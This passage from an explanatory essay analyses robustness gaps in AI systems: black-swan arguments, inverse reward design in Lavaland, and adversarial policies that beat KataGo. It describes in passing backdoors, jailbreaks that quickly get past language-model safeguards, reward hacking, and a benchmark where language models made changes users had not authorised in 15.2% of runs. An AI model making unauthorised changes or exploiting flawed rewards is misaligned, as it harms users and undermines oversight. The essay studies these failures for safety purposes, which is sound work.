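The theorem's comparison also gives 9 for the inspection example if the set consists of one model without ruin and one with a 1% chance of ruin. This figure depends on someone having included a model with ruin in the set.

### Is catastrophe inevitable?

Jin and Lee argue that black swan events are inevitable in sufficiently complex AI systems, however intensively people test them. Their formal argument adapts theorems by Lee and colleagues. The inspection example contradicts their Theorem 3.2, which rules out any gap when there are only two states or one decision. Their Theorem 3.3 is that, for any environment with at least three states and two steps, one can construct a perceived model whose best policy is catastrophically bad in the true model.

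"Any environment" is too strong. If every action has the same effect, all policies have the same value and no misperception can produce a gap. The original theorem shows only that the best policy changes in some world, possibly by a tiny amount.

A more serious problem is that Theorem 3.3 only shows that a harmful misperception can be constructed. It gives no probability that a real planner has one. Similarly, somebody could draw a false map of any mountain road that sends drivers over the edge, but that does not show that the maps in their cars are false. The paper's conclusion that a black swan "occurs with non-zero probability" does not follow from the theorem, and neither does the claim of inevitability.

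A better argument appears in the comments on Corollary 3.4. Suppose a planner never revises its view of a hazard, its policy keeps exposing it to that hazard, and each exposure carries at least some fixed positive chance of disaster. The chance of escaping every time shrinks towards zero as exposures accumulate, as in the waiting-time formula, so the disaster almost surely happens eventually. This argument is valid and does not depend on the number of states or the shape of any distortion curve.

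But its conditions can fail. Exposure can end. If a machine has a one-in-a-million chance of ruin per use and is retired after 1,000 uses, its lifetime chance of ruin is 0.1%. Somebody can revise the model after a near miss. The chance per exposure can also fall. If it starts at 1% and halves each time, the chances add up to 2%, so the total risk never exceeds that, however long the planner runs. A general precaution, such as a switch that stops the machine at any unusual vibration, can lower the chance of ruin even if nobody has modelled the cause.

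The failure of one system also need not be a catastrophe. *Safety Cases* (2024), on how developers could justify claiming that an AI system is safe, describes rare failures that escape evaluation as a fundamental barrier to showing that every system in a large population will always behave safely. The paper therefore focuses on arrangements where an unacceptable outcome would require many systems to misbehave together. For example, if three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in 100, all three will miss the same action only one time in a million. But safeguards that share a perceived model are not independent. Three monitors that learned from the maintenance log without ruined machines could all miss the same danger.

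### Why models stay wrong

Jin and Lee give two reasons to expect that large gaps will always arise. One is that people disagree about rewards. Some researchers think advanced AI needs heavy restrictions to prevent disaster, while others see it as a tool that poses a negligible threat to humanity's survival. At least one group must have a distorted view, and Jin and Lee infer a permanent gap from this.

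The inference does not hold, because people can disagree about rewards and still act the same way. People who put the loss from ruin at 200, 1,000 and 5,000 disagree greatly, yet they would all inspect the machine. The mistaken group may also be the more cautious one, in which case the gap comes from excessive caution rather than a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement that Jin and Lee describe is also about whether the extreme scenarios are realistic, which is a question of probabilities.

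Their other reason, blind spots in transition probabilities, has better support. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that tiny changes to an image can make a neural network mislabel it. Later researchers demonstrated attacks through physical objects and *backdoors*, hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. According to Jin and Lee, the field considered each kind of attack unlikely or impractical until somebody demonstrated it. They add that *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a language model's safeguards, often appear within days of each update to those safeguards.

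This history makes further surprises likely, at least where attackers are looking for weaknesses. It is weaker evidence for catastrophe, since researchers demonstrated many of these attacks before the attacks had caused any great loss. Jailbreaks are also an odd example of a black swan, because if one appears within days of each update, a developer can plan for the next one without knowing what form it will take.

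The paper concedes that perfect avoidance is unrealistic and sets the practical goal of reducing the gap over time. That goal makes sense whether or not catastrophe is inevitable, as long as some hazards are missing from the model and people have a way of finding them.

### Regret in two loops

To describe whether a system is improving, Jin and Lee use *regret*, a measure of how much worse a learner does than a comparator. Their version has two loops. In the fast loop, the planner improves its policy N times while the perceived model stays the same. In the slow loop, the community updates the perceived model when new attacks or other evidence contradict it. If Δₜ is the average gap of the N policies in period t, then

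regret after T periods = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T) / T

The fast loop can widen the true gap. Suppose the perceived model omits ruin and the comparator is the true model. The planner skips half of its inspections, then three quarters, then all of them. Its own score improves each time, while its true gap rises from 4.5 to 6.75 to 9. Only an update in the slow loop can add ruin to the model.

Jin and Lee call a system *antifragile* if its regret falls as T grows, apart from random fluctuations, and *fragile* if its regret rises. Taleb coined "antifragile" for things that gain from shocks, whereas robust things only withstand them. Jin and Lee say that systems with constant regret are rarely observed, because threats accumulate and systems tend to drift toward fragility or antifragility.

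The definition is easy to test on the inspection example. Suppose that a company skips inspections for two periods and then loses a machine. It orders inspections from then on, and its gap falls from 9 to 0.5, because some staff still skip occasionally. The first row of the table shows this company, and the other rows show some variations:

| Gap in each period | Running average | Classification |
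|---|---|---|
| 9, 9, 0.5, 0.5 | 9, 9, 6.2, 4.75 | antifragile |
| 9, 9, 0.5, 0.5, 4 | 9, 9, 6.2, 4.75, 4.6 | antifragile |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0.03, 0.05 | fragile |
| 0, 0, 9 (measured) | 0, 0, 3 | fragile |

The company in the first row qualifies as antifragile, although it has only applied an ordinary patch after an accident. In the second row, the gap later rises from 0.5 to 4, but the average gap still falls because 4 is below the previous average of 4.75. The system in the third row is much safer than either but counts as fragile. The definition classifies systems by the trend in their average gap, so a bad start makes it easier to qualify as antifragile.

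The last row shows what can happen when the comparator is the best feasible model. The company skips inspections throughout, so its true gap is always 9. For two periods the comparator also omits ruin, so the measured gap is zero. Once the comparator includes ruin, the measured regret rises and the company counts as fragile, although discovering the hazard was the first step towards fixing it.

### How antifragility differs from patching

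Jin and Lee distinguish antifragility from patching in the appendices, but not in the formal definition. They write that current training methods, such as training on inputs designed to cause errors, can lead to "whack-a-mole", in which developers fix each weakness after somebody finds it. An antifragile system would look for stresses under safe conditions and use each failure to prepare for related ones. It would also adapt continuously, perhaps automatically, instead of waiting for the next version. The aim is for new vulnerabilities to appear less often.

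That rate would be a better test than the running average. After a pump burns out, one company might order inspections of all pumps of the same type. Another might discover that its logs leave out scrapped machines, correct the logs, and find unsuspected risks in its fans and compressors. The average gap can fall at both companies, but only the second has reason to expect fewer new kinds of failure. Counting new kinds of failure per period could distinguish the two companies, although the count would also rise if people looked harder. The regret definition does at least exclude patching that is too slow, because regret rises when new weaknesses appear faster than people fix them.

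An agent must also survive a failure to learn from it. For dangerous settings, Jin and Lee recommend simulations, isolated test networks and gradual releases to small groups of users. But a simulator in which machines never break will not reveal the ruin that a breakdown could cause. Near misses are more promising because they come from the world rather than the model. The paper's example is security software that analyses logs of new intrusion attempts and adds the patterns to a simulation to prepare later models for them.

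### The limits of learning from change

A year earlier, Jin (2024) had proposed a stricter definition in *Preparing for Black Swans*, based on total regret. This is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator that can change its action as the world changes. A system is antifragile if its total regret is a strictly concave function of how much the world has changed, meaning each additional unit of change adds less regret than the one before. If regret is the square root of the amount of change, for example, 100 units of change produce a regret of 10 and 400 units produce 20.

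The patched company would fail this test in a world that changes at a steady rate. If its gap stays at 0.5, its total regret after T periods is 17 + 0.5T, so each further period of change adds another 0.5.

Even Jin's definition does not require a system to do better when the world changes more. The regret function is never negative, and a strictly concave function that starts to fall will eventually drop below zero. So if the function is defined for every amount of change, however large, total regret must keep rising with the amount of change. Such a system benefits only from variation in that amount. With the square-root function, a system that faces 0 units of change half the time and 100 units the other half has an average regret of 5, while one that always faces 50 units has a regret of about 7.1.

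This is close to the approach of Taleb and Douady, who define antifragility by how the distribution of payoffs responds to volatility. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) extends their idea to systems of several language-model agents. It tests whether the agents' response to stress has a shape compatible with later antifragile adaptation, but does not claim that the agents improve immediately.

Known lower bounds on regret suggest that no algorithm can meet Jin's standard in every changing world. Suppose a coin toss at each step decides which of two actions loses 1. Any learner, however experienced, loses 0.5 per step on average, while a comparator that knows every toss in advance loses nothing, so regret grows by 0.5 per step. Zhang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to show that worst-case regret is at least proportional to √(T(1 + V)), where T is the number of steps and V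 is the amount of change. If V grows in proportion to T, so does this bound.

These results do not show that catastrophe is inevitable in an unchanging world. In the inspection example, the gap falls to zero once the model includes ruin with the correct probability and loss.

Jin replies that real environments are often less hostile than the ones in the proofs. Hidden states may explain changes that look random, and physical systems often change smoothly. If the coin alternates between heads and tails, a learner that detects the pattern stops losing. But Jin also warns that modelling an environment as smooth or predictable may exclude surprises. A learner that relies on the alternation will choose wrongly when the pattern breaks, and its low regret until then does not help if that one mistake is ruinous. Where prediction fails, Jin turns to methods that emphasise adaptation and recovery,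 which can help only if the system survives the first failure.

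## Lavaland: a robot meets terrain its designer never priced

A planner can survive its first encounter with an unforeseen hazard if it avoids whatever its designer never considered. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way a robot could do this. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she writes a reward that favours short routes and discourages driving on grass. The robot then drives into lava, which Alice never thought about.

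The robot's map is accurate and shows the lava as reachable terrain, so the only error is in the value assigned to the lava. A 2026 survey, *Towards Safe World Models*, classifies this as a specification error and notes that planning can fail in this way even when every physical prediction is right.

### Why the literal planner crosses the lava

A small grid with invented numbers shows the mechanism. The robot moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right.

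| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt | dirt |
| Middle | start | dirt | **lava** | dirt | target |
| Bottom | grass | grass | grass | grass | grass |

Alice tests the robot in the training world, where the centre cell is grass. Her written reward is −1 for entering a dirt cell, −4 for grass and +10 for the target. The direct route scores −1 − 4 − 1 + 10 = 4. A detour along the top row enters five dirt cells and scores −5 + 10 = 5. The robot takes the detour, as Alice wants.

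After deployment, the centre cell is lava. Alice's reward has no entry for lava, so that cell adds 0 and the direct route scores −1 + 0 − 1 + 10 = 8. This is higher than the score of the detour or any route in the training world, so a planner that takes the reward literally chooses the direct route. If the true reward for entering lava is −100, that route is worth −92, and the robustness gap is 5 − (−92) = 97.

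Giving unknown terrain the same reward as dirt would not help, because the direct route would still score 7. The robot takes the detour only if the reward for lava is below −3.

### The written reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants, made with a particular world in mind. They mainly assume that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the training world. Alice's reward is therefore good evidence about dirt and grass but no evidence about lava, because the robot would have behaved the same way in training whatever value she had given lava.

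To make this precise, let *w* be a candidate for the true reward, written as a list of prices, one for each terrain. Let φ̃ be the list of how often the robot enters each terrain when it follows the written reward in the training world. Multiplying each price by its count and adding up gives w·φ̃, the score that the candidate assigns to that behaviour. The probability of the candidate, given the written reward, is then

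P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's prior probability, and β is how skilled the robot assumes the designer to be. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written, using the behaviour each would have produced. Because of the division by Z(w), a candidate gains support only if the behaviour from Alice's reward scores well under that candidate compared with the behaviour from the other rewards she could have written.

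Suppose that Alice could have written only two rewards, one leading to the detour in training and one to the direct route across the grass. Take β = 1 and four candidates that are equally likely beforehand. Three of them match Alice's values for dirt, grass and the target, and differ only on lava. Under each of these, the detour is worth 5 and the direct training route 4, so the probability that Alice would choose the detour is e⁵/(e⁵ + e⁴), or 73%. The fourth treats grass like dirt, which makes the direct training route worth 7 and lowers that probability to 12%. The second column below shows these figures rescaled to add up to 100%. The other columns show how the two routes compare under each candidate in the world with lava.

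| Candidate true reward | Probability | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written, lava 0 | 31.6% | 8 | 5 |
| As written, lava −100 | 31.6% | −92 | 5 |
| As written, lava +100 | 31.6% | 108 | 5 |
| Grass priced like dirt, lava 0 | 5.2% | 8 | 5 |
| *Average* | | 8 | 5 |
| *Worst case* | | −92 | 5 |

Trusting Alice more does not determine how lava should be valued. Raising β to 3 lowers the fourth candidate's probability below 0.1%, but the three possible lava values remain exactly equally likely.

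In realistic problems, Z(w) takes too much computation to calculate, because a designer could have written infinitely many rewards and each one requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of possible written rewards. The other sums over routes through the training world instead of over rewards, which amounts to pretending that Alice demonstrated the desired behaviour β times.

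### Planning for the worst candidate

Inferring candidate rewards keeps the robot off the lava only if the robot also uses the disagreement between them when it plans. In the table, the direct route's average value is 8, the same as its literal score, because the candidates at −100 and +100 cancel out. Planning for the average reward always has this weakness, since it is the same as planning with a single reward that gives each terrain its average value.

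Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a sample of candidates w₁, w₂ and so on from the inferred distribution and choose the route with the best worst case:

choose the route that maximises the minimum over i of [wᵢ·φ(route) − cᵢ]

Here φ(route) counts the terrains along the route. In the grid, the worst case is −92 for the direct route and 5 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. This protection depends on which candidates are sampled. If 31.6% of candidates assign lava −100, ten draws miss all of them about 2% of the time. If fewer candidates did, keeping the miss rate that low would require a larger sample.

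The offset cᵢ gives the candidates a common zero. Adding the same amount to a candidate's value for every route doesn't change how it ranks them, but it can change which candidate gives the worst case. For example, subtracting 200 from both values in the first row of the table still leaves the direct route 3 higher than the detour, but the values become −192 and −195. These are now the worst cases for the two routes, so the robot takes the direct route and crosses the lava. Setting cᵢ to each candidate's value for the behaviour seen in training removes the problem. In the grid, that behaviour has the same value as the detour, so the detour scores 0 under every candidate and the direct route scores −97 under the one that penalises lava.

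This reference point worked best of the three the paper compared, probably because the test worlds resembled the training world. Another was the robot's starting position, which tends to keep the robot where it is when the candidates disagree strongly.

A second choice, whether to find the worst candidate once for the whole route or separately at each step, made more difference. Suppose a route crosses lava and ice, and the sample holds two candidates, one that scores lava at −100 and ice at +100 and another that does the reverse. Over the whole route, the two terrains cancel out under both candidates. Step by step, each terrain counts as −100, so the robot stays away. The step-by-step rule was considerably more robust in the experiments because it needs only one pessimistic sample for each terrain, whereas the whole-route rule needs a single sample that is pessimistic about all of them.

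### The four experiments

Lavaland is a set of randomly generated grid maps. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps are about 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how often the robot's route touched lava in four conditions.

In the *side-effect* condition, the robot has a separate marker for each terrain, including lava, but lava never occurs in training. In the *reward-hacking* condition, it has two sensors whose readings always match in training. When lava appears later, the first sensor classifies it as target and the second as grass. The written reward uses only the first sensor, so a robot that follows it literally may head for the lava. Rewards based on the second sensor explain the training behaviour equally well, so the cautious robot prefers a target that both sensors classify as target.

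The other two conditions remove the terrain markers. The robot instead sees each cell as 50 numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution that depends on the terrain. In the *raw-observation* condition, the experimenters took 1,000 samples of the known terrains and fitted a linear formula that scores the target at about +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. Lava was not among the known terrains, so the formula gives it an arbitrary score. In the *classifier* condition, software first labels each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depends on that label.

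| Condition | Literal robot | Inference with cautious planning |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | often misled by the unpriced lava | avoided lava |
| Reward hacking | misled by the fooled sensor | entered deceptive cells less often |
| Raw observations | misled by arbitrary scores | avoided lava, much as in the simpler conditions |
| Classifier | did worse, because lava can pass for a target | also did worse |

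The paper gives the crossing rates only in a bar chart, without exact numbers. The chart's scale is marked up to 40% for the first two conditions and 80% for the last two. The chart also appears in the lead researcher's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). One reviewer for NIPS 2017, which accepted the paper, asked what the error bars meant, and another wanted a test on a real problem with a reward from a human.

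The main gap in the evidence is that no human designer took part. In the first two conditions the experimenters drew the written reward at random, and in the others they chose it themselves. The results show that the method works if designers make the kind of mistake it assumes, but not that designers make that kind of mistake.

### What the robot must be able to sense

The robot can avoid lava without a concept of it. In the raw-observation condition, it receives only 50 numbers per cell, and the cautious planner avoids lava because those numbers differ from anything in training. Many candidate reward functions score the familiar readings alike but the new ones differently.

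If lava gave the same readings as dirt, every candidate would have to assign the two the same value. The first three candidates in the grid would then all value the direct route at 7, and the robot would cross because there would be no disagreement to indicate danger. The method fails when a hazard has no distinctive reading, as with thin ice under snow.

The set of candidate rewards also has to contain something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only linear rewards, which give each feature a fixed weight, and they use colour as an example of where this fails. If the robot sensed terrain as amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of fixed weights on those amounts would reproduce what Alice wants.

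The difficulty is milder in the classifier condition, where Alice's reward depends on labels that are not a linear function of the raw numbers. The inference has to find a linear reward that imitates the resulting behaviour and also identify where that imitation is unreliable.

### Too much caution, and asking instead

A robot that avoids everything new also avoids good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the centre cell in the grid held gold worth +100, the cautious robot would still take the detour and forgo 103 in reward, slightly more than the 97 it saves by avoiding lava. But the robot could come back for the gold later.

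Most new terrain is probably ordinary. If the new cell were gravel, which Alice would have given the same reward as dirt, the detour would lose 2 units of reward. Over many new terrains, some like gravel and some like lava, always taking the detour gives a higher average reward than crossing if more than about 2% of them are like lava. Where there is no detour, avoiding new terrain can mean giving up the whole task.

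The paper proposes using the inferred distribution to decide what to ask the designer. In the grid, one question about lava would resolve nearly everything that matters. If asking carried no penalty and the answer were correct, the robot could take the better route in each case, for an expected value of about 39 under the probabilities in the table, compared with 5 for the cautious plan and 8 for the averaging plan.

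*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a method that uses such questions. The robot has the designer's model of the world as well as its own. It lists the states that no optimal plan visits in the designer's model, treats them as possibly forbidden, and looks for a plan that avoids them all. In the grid, the centre cell is on that list because the best training route goes round it, so the robot would take the detour without asking. If a wall blocked the detour, the robot would ask whether it must avoid the cell.

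In five kinds of grid task, the robot asked an average of 1 to 14 questions, depending on the task and grid size. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, broke at least one of the user's expectations in almost every setting. This is weak evidence against the original inverse reward design, because the simplified version replaced its inference with fixed rewards and penalties. The test was also easy for the new method, because the answers to its questions came directly from the correct list of forbidden states.

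Mechergui and Sreedharan also argue that there may be no single true reward to infer. A supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state, will approve only rewards that make the robot press the wrong one. But this example works only if the rewards are for pressing switches. A reward for reaching the safe state would produce the right behaviour under both the supervisor's beliefs and the true wiring. Lavaland's rewards are also for states, since they are assigned to terrain rather than movements.

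A more recent paper, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), tries to identify what a robot should ask about when it learns from demonstrations. It replaces the single skill parameter β with one for each feature of the task. A value near zero means the demonstrator attended too little to that feature for the robot to learn how much it matters, so the robot requests a new demonstration focused on it. Like the grid example, the method assumes someone has already supplied a list of candidate features.

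### Worst cases without a list of candidates

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, plan for the worst reward in a much larger set. They start from a *reference policy*, a known way of behaving, and consider every true reward that has a given correlation r with the written reward on the situations which that policy meets. Their planner then maximises its value under the worst of these. They prove that its improvement on the reference policy is at least

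r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

in units of the true reward's standard deviation. G is the improvement in the written reward, in the same kind of unit. The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference policy seldom goes.

With r = 0.8 and G = 1, a χ² of 2 guarantees an improvement of 0.2. If χ² is 10, the guarantee falls to −1, so the same apparent gain could actually be a loss. In five test environments, the planner had better worst-case results than an earlier method that relies on one written reward and penalises departures from the reference policy. The planner is designed to optimise worst-case results, but its average reward was also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations.

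The correlation places no limit on the true reward of a state that the reference policy never visits, so that reward could be arbitrarily low. The proof therefore covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits. If the reference policy takes the detour, the planner has the same reason to avoid the centre cell as in Lavaland, whether the cell holds lava or gold.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

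Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that a robot needs the right kind of uncertainty. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested a common substitute, uncertainty about what will happen next. A simulated robot had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, and its planner penalised routes where several learned models made different predictions. The strongest penalty raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%.

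Collisions rose from 52 to 68 in 200 runs, so the evidence that the penalty did harm is weaker than the evidence that it failed to help. Disagreement between the models correlated only weakly (0.11) with the danger of collision. The penalty steered the robot towards places where its motion was predictable, which could be right beside an obstacle.

Using a laser range sensor to penalise routes that passed close to obstacles cut the collision rate to 1%. A small network trained on records of earlier collisions cut it to 14%. Both remedies depend on knowing beforehand that collisions are the danger, so neither would have helped Alice's robot avoid lava. Wang also limits the finding to settings where the robot can't observe everything and where losses are abrupt.

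### Omissions that block a plan and omissions that improve it

Some current work on novelty deals with omissions that are easier to handle. In *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), a robot lacks knowledge that it needs to reach its goal, so it generates hypotheses about what is missing, plans with them, and acts to check them. It has a reason to look because planning with the original model usually fails. When lava is left out of the reward, planning still succeeds and the direct route looks better. Checking a hypothesis about the lava by driving into it would destroy the robot.

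An evaluation that records only whether a system completed its task can miss this kind of harm too. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 leading language models 201 simulated office tasks and checked for changes the user had not authorised. These occurred in 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of those that achieved the requested goal. They were most frequent when the instructions were ambiguous, but still occurred in 8.4% of runs on tasks with clear instructions and a trap in how the data were linked. The benchmark can count such changes because its designers specified the limits of the user's permission for every task, whereas Alice's reward included no such information about lava.

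## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses while sure of winning

Alice's robot crosses the lava because Alice never specified a penalty for it. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, learned to evaluate positions from tens of millions of games against itself, and its evaluations are good enough to beat any human in ordinary play on even terms. But in one unusual kind of position, it rates itself almost certain to win when it is about to lose.

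In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of points. The empty points next to a connected group of stones are its *liberties*. A player captures an opponent's group by occupying its last liberty. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo predicts the immediate effect of a move perfectly, because the rules of Go determine it. Judging who will win many moves before the end is harder, so KataGo uses a neural network to estimate it. Given a position, the network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Training fits the move probabilities to the results of KataGo's searches, and the winning chances to the results of its games against itself.

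A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, adding one position at a time, and each addition counts as one *visit*. To decide where to add the next position, the search walks down the tree. At each of KataGo's turns it follows the move with the highest

V + α × p × √(N − 1) / (1 + n)

V is the average winning chance over the positions examined after that move, and p is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of positions examined from the current point in the tree, and n is the number examined after that move. The second term favours plausible moves that the search has hardly explored, and the constant α sets how strongly. On the opponent's turns, the search subtracts that term and chooses the move with the lowest result. When the visits run out, KataGo usually plays the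 move it has examined most.

The rules determine the value of a finished game, but few lines of search reach the end of the game. The network estimates the value of every other *leaf*, the last position on a line. KataGo's model therefore includes any type of position that the network misjudges, but gives it far too small a penalty, like the penalty of 50 for the ruined machine.

### An opponent trained to beat it

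In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This *adversary* started from a random network and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict the reply, but it could not see the network's weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo, then the latest version with gradually more search.

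The first attack exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9% of the games. In a sample of 250 games, its network always put its winning chance above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a win by 134 points on average, but KataGo won only 1.2% of them. The adversary's much smaller network estimated the adversary's chances at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%, so the positions were not inherently hard to judge.

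Wang and colleagues then added a rule against early passing, which defeated this attack completely, and trained a new adversary against the patched program. The new adversary sets up a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo had until move 189 to save the ring, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find.

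This *cyclic* attack also works without the patch, and it keeps working when KataGo searches:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is stronger than any human at a little over 128 visits. The adversary's true win rate against KataGo at ten million visits, which take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, because only 50 games were played. Even the low end is remarkable for such a weak player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary, and it settled at roughly a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

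In the games it loses, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less extreme.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a KataGo variant that the team had not built. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, each with 100,000 visits per move.

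Other Go programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best humans almost never beat either program.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information about liberties from stone to stone and, in a ring, counts the same liberties several times, which makes the group look much safer than it is. An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the view that the ring itself matters. They changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring no longer closed. The evaluations of many KataGo versions changed dramatically, even though the change altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same. Rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's games against itself had given it little chance to correct the mistake.

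### Why deeper search helps only partly

Search can correct the network only by reaching positions the network evaluates correctly, such as those after the ring has been captured. Suppose a careless move lets the opponent capture the ring eight moves later. Of the first 1,000 positions the search examines after that move, 990 come before the capture and ten come after it. The network estimates a 99% chance of winning in each of the 990 and 1% in each of the ten. The average is 98%, so the careless move still ranks above a safe one that scores 97%. As the search examines more positions, it follows the opponent's strongest replies more often, and the average eventually falls.

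Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. They then took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits per move and gave it a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five.

These five positions were harder because the adversary had trained against deeper search. In a sample of 25 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after the last chance to avoid it. At ten million visits, with an adversary that had trained longer, the average was 8.4 moves. If each side has ten plausible moves per turn, those two extra moves multiply the number of lines in a tree search by 100.

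More computation reduced KataGo's losses, whereas in the experiments of Tian and colleagues it sometimes made plans worse. The results probably differ because KataGo looks ahead with the true rules instead of a learned model. A deep enough search would therefore correct any error in the network's scores, although searching that deeply may be infeasible.

### Three attempts at a defence

Since December 2022, KataGo's developers have started a small share of its training games, initially 0.08%, from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this defence and two others would hold against newly trained adversaries.

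In their second defence, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's was *convolutional*, meaning that it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which might explain why it loses track of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program around a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

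New versions of the cyclic attack beat all three:

| Defence | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, network of December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Same | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, network of May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
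| Same | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the compute used for the earlier adversaries from which the new ones started. The last figure is so high because the transformer program had much less training than KataGo, though at 32,768 visits it still plays at the level of top human players, according to Tseng and colleagues. Its losses make it unlikely that convolution alone causes the weakness, so the main remaining candidates are self-play training or deep learning more generally.

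Defending against a known attack took little computation and was effective. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from two of the new adversaries to the training games. One adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other's from 91% to zero. The second had used a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. But it then took only 293 days of computing on a single graphics processor to adapt an older adversary into the one that won 56% of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. This is the whack-a-mole pattern that Jin and Lee describe. Over the nine rounds of the arms race, training the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defences.

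The arms race also made the program weaker in ordinary play. The final version lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo it started from. Tseng and colleagues still think a full defence may be possible with a large enough collection of attacks, if researchers can find more efficient ways to generate varied ones. The network apparently learns each variant separately, although they all look like the same trick to a human.

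### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still treat the problem as open. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) lists the attacks on KataGo among the remaining imperfections of programs that learn by self-play. In August 2026 the former world champion Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to the program AlphaGo in 2017, said on a livestream that the top Go programs are now beatable. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reports that the method is to play chaotic moves that look like a beginner's, and that it can work even when the program starts with nine extra stones. This matches Pelrine's results, but Ke gave no count of games.

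KataGo has become stronger. The project announced a "very strong large model" in April 2026 and has since released transformer networks. These misread complicated fights less often, according to *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, a post from the Go analysis service AI Sensei. Fewer misreadings should improve average play, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained shows that a transformer architecture alone does not remove the weakness. A much larger network with more training might do better, but testing that would require training a new adversary against it.

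A match in July 2026 doesn't settle the question either, because it seems to have tested KataGo's ordinary strength under a handicap and not its handling of rings. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game to KataGo and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). He had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, and five hours per game against KataGo's 20 seconds per move. In the second game, he chose an opening that would leave little open space and then carefully protected his lead, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

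### What a trained opponent measures

With an adversary, researchers can measure part of the robustness gap before any harm occurs. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0, and KataGo's only opponent is the cyclic adversary, the best policy has a value close to 1, because a competent human beats this adversary in practically every game. KataGo's value at 4,096 visits is 0.027, so the gap is about 0.97. At ten million visits, the gap is about 0.72. Some other opponent might do better against KataGo, so these figures are lower bounds on its gap against the worst possible opponent.

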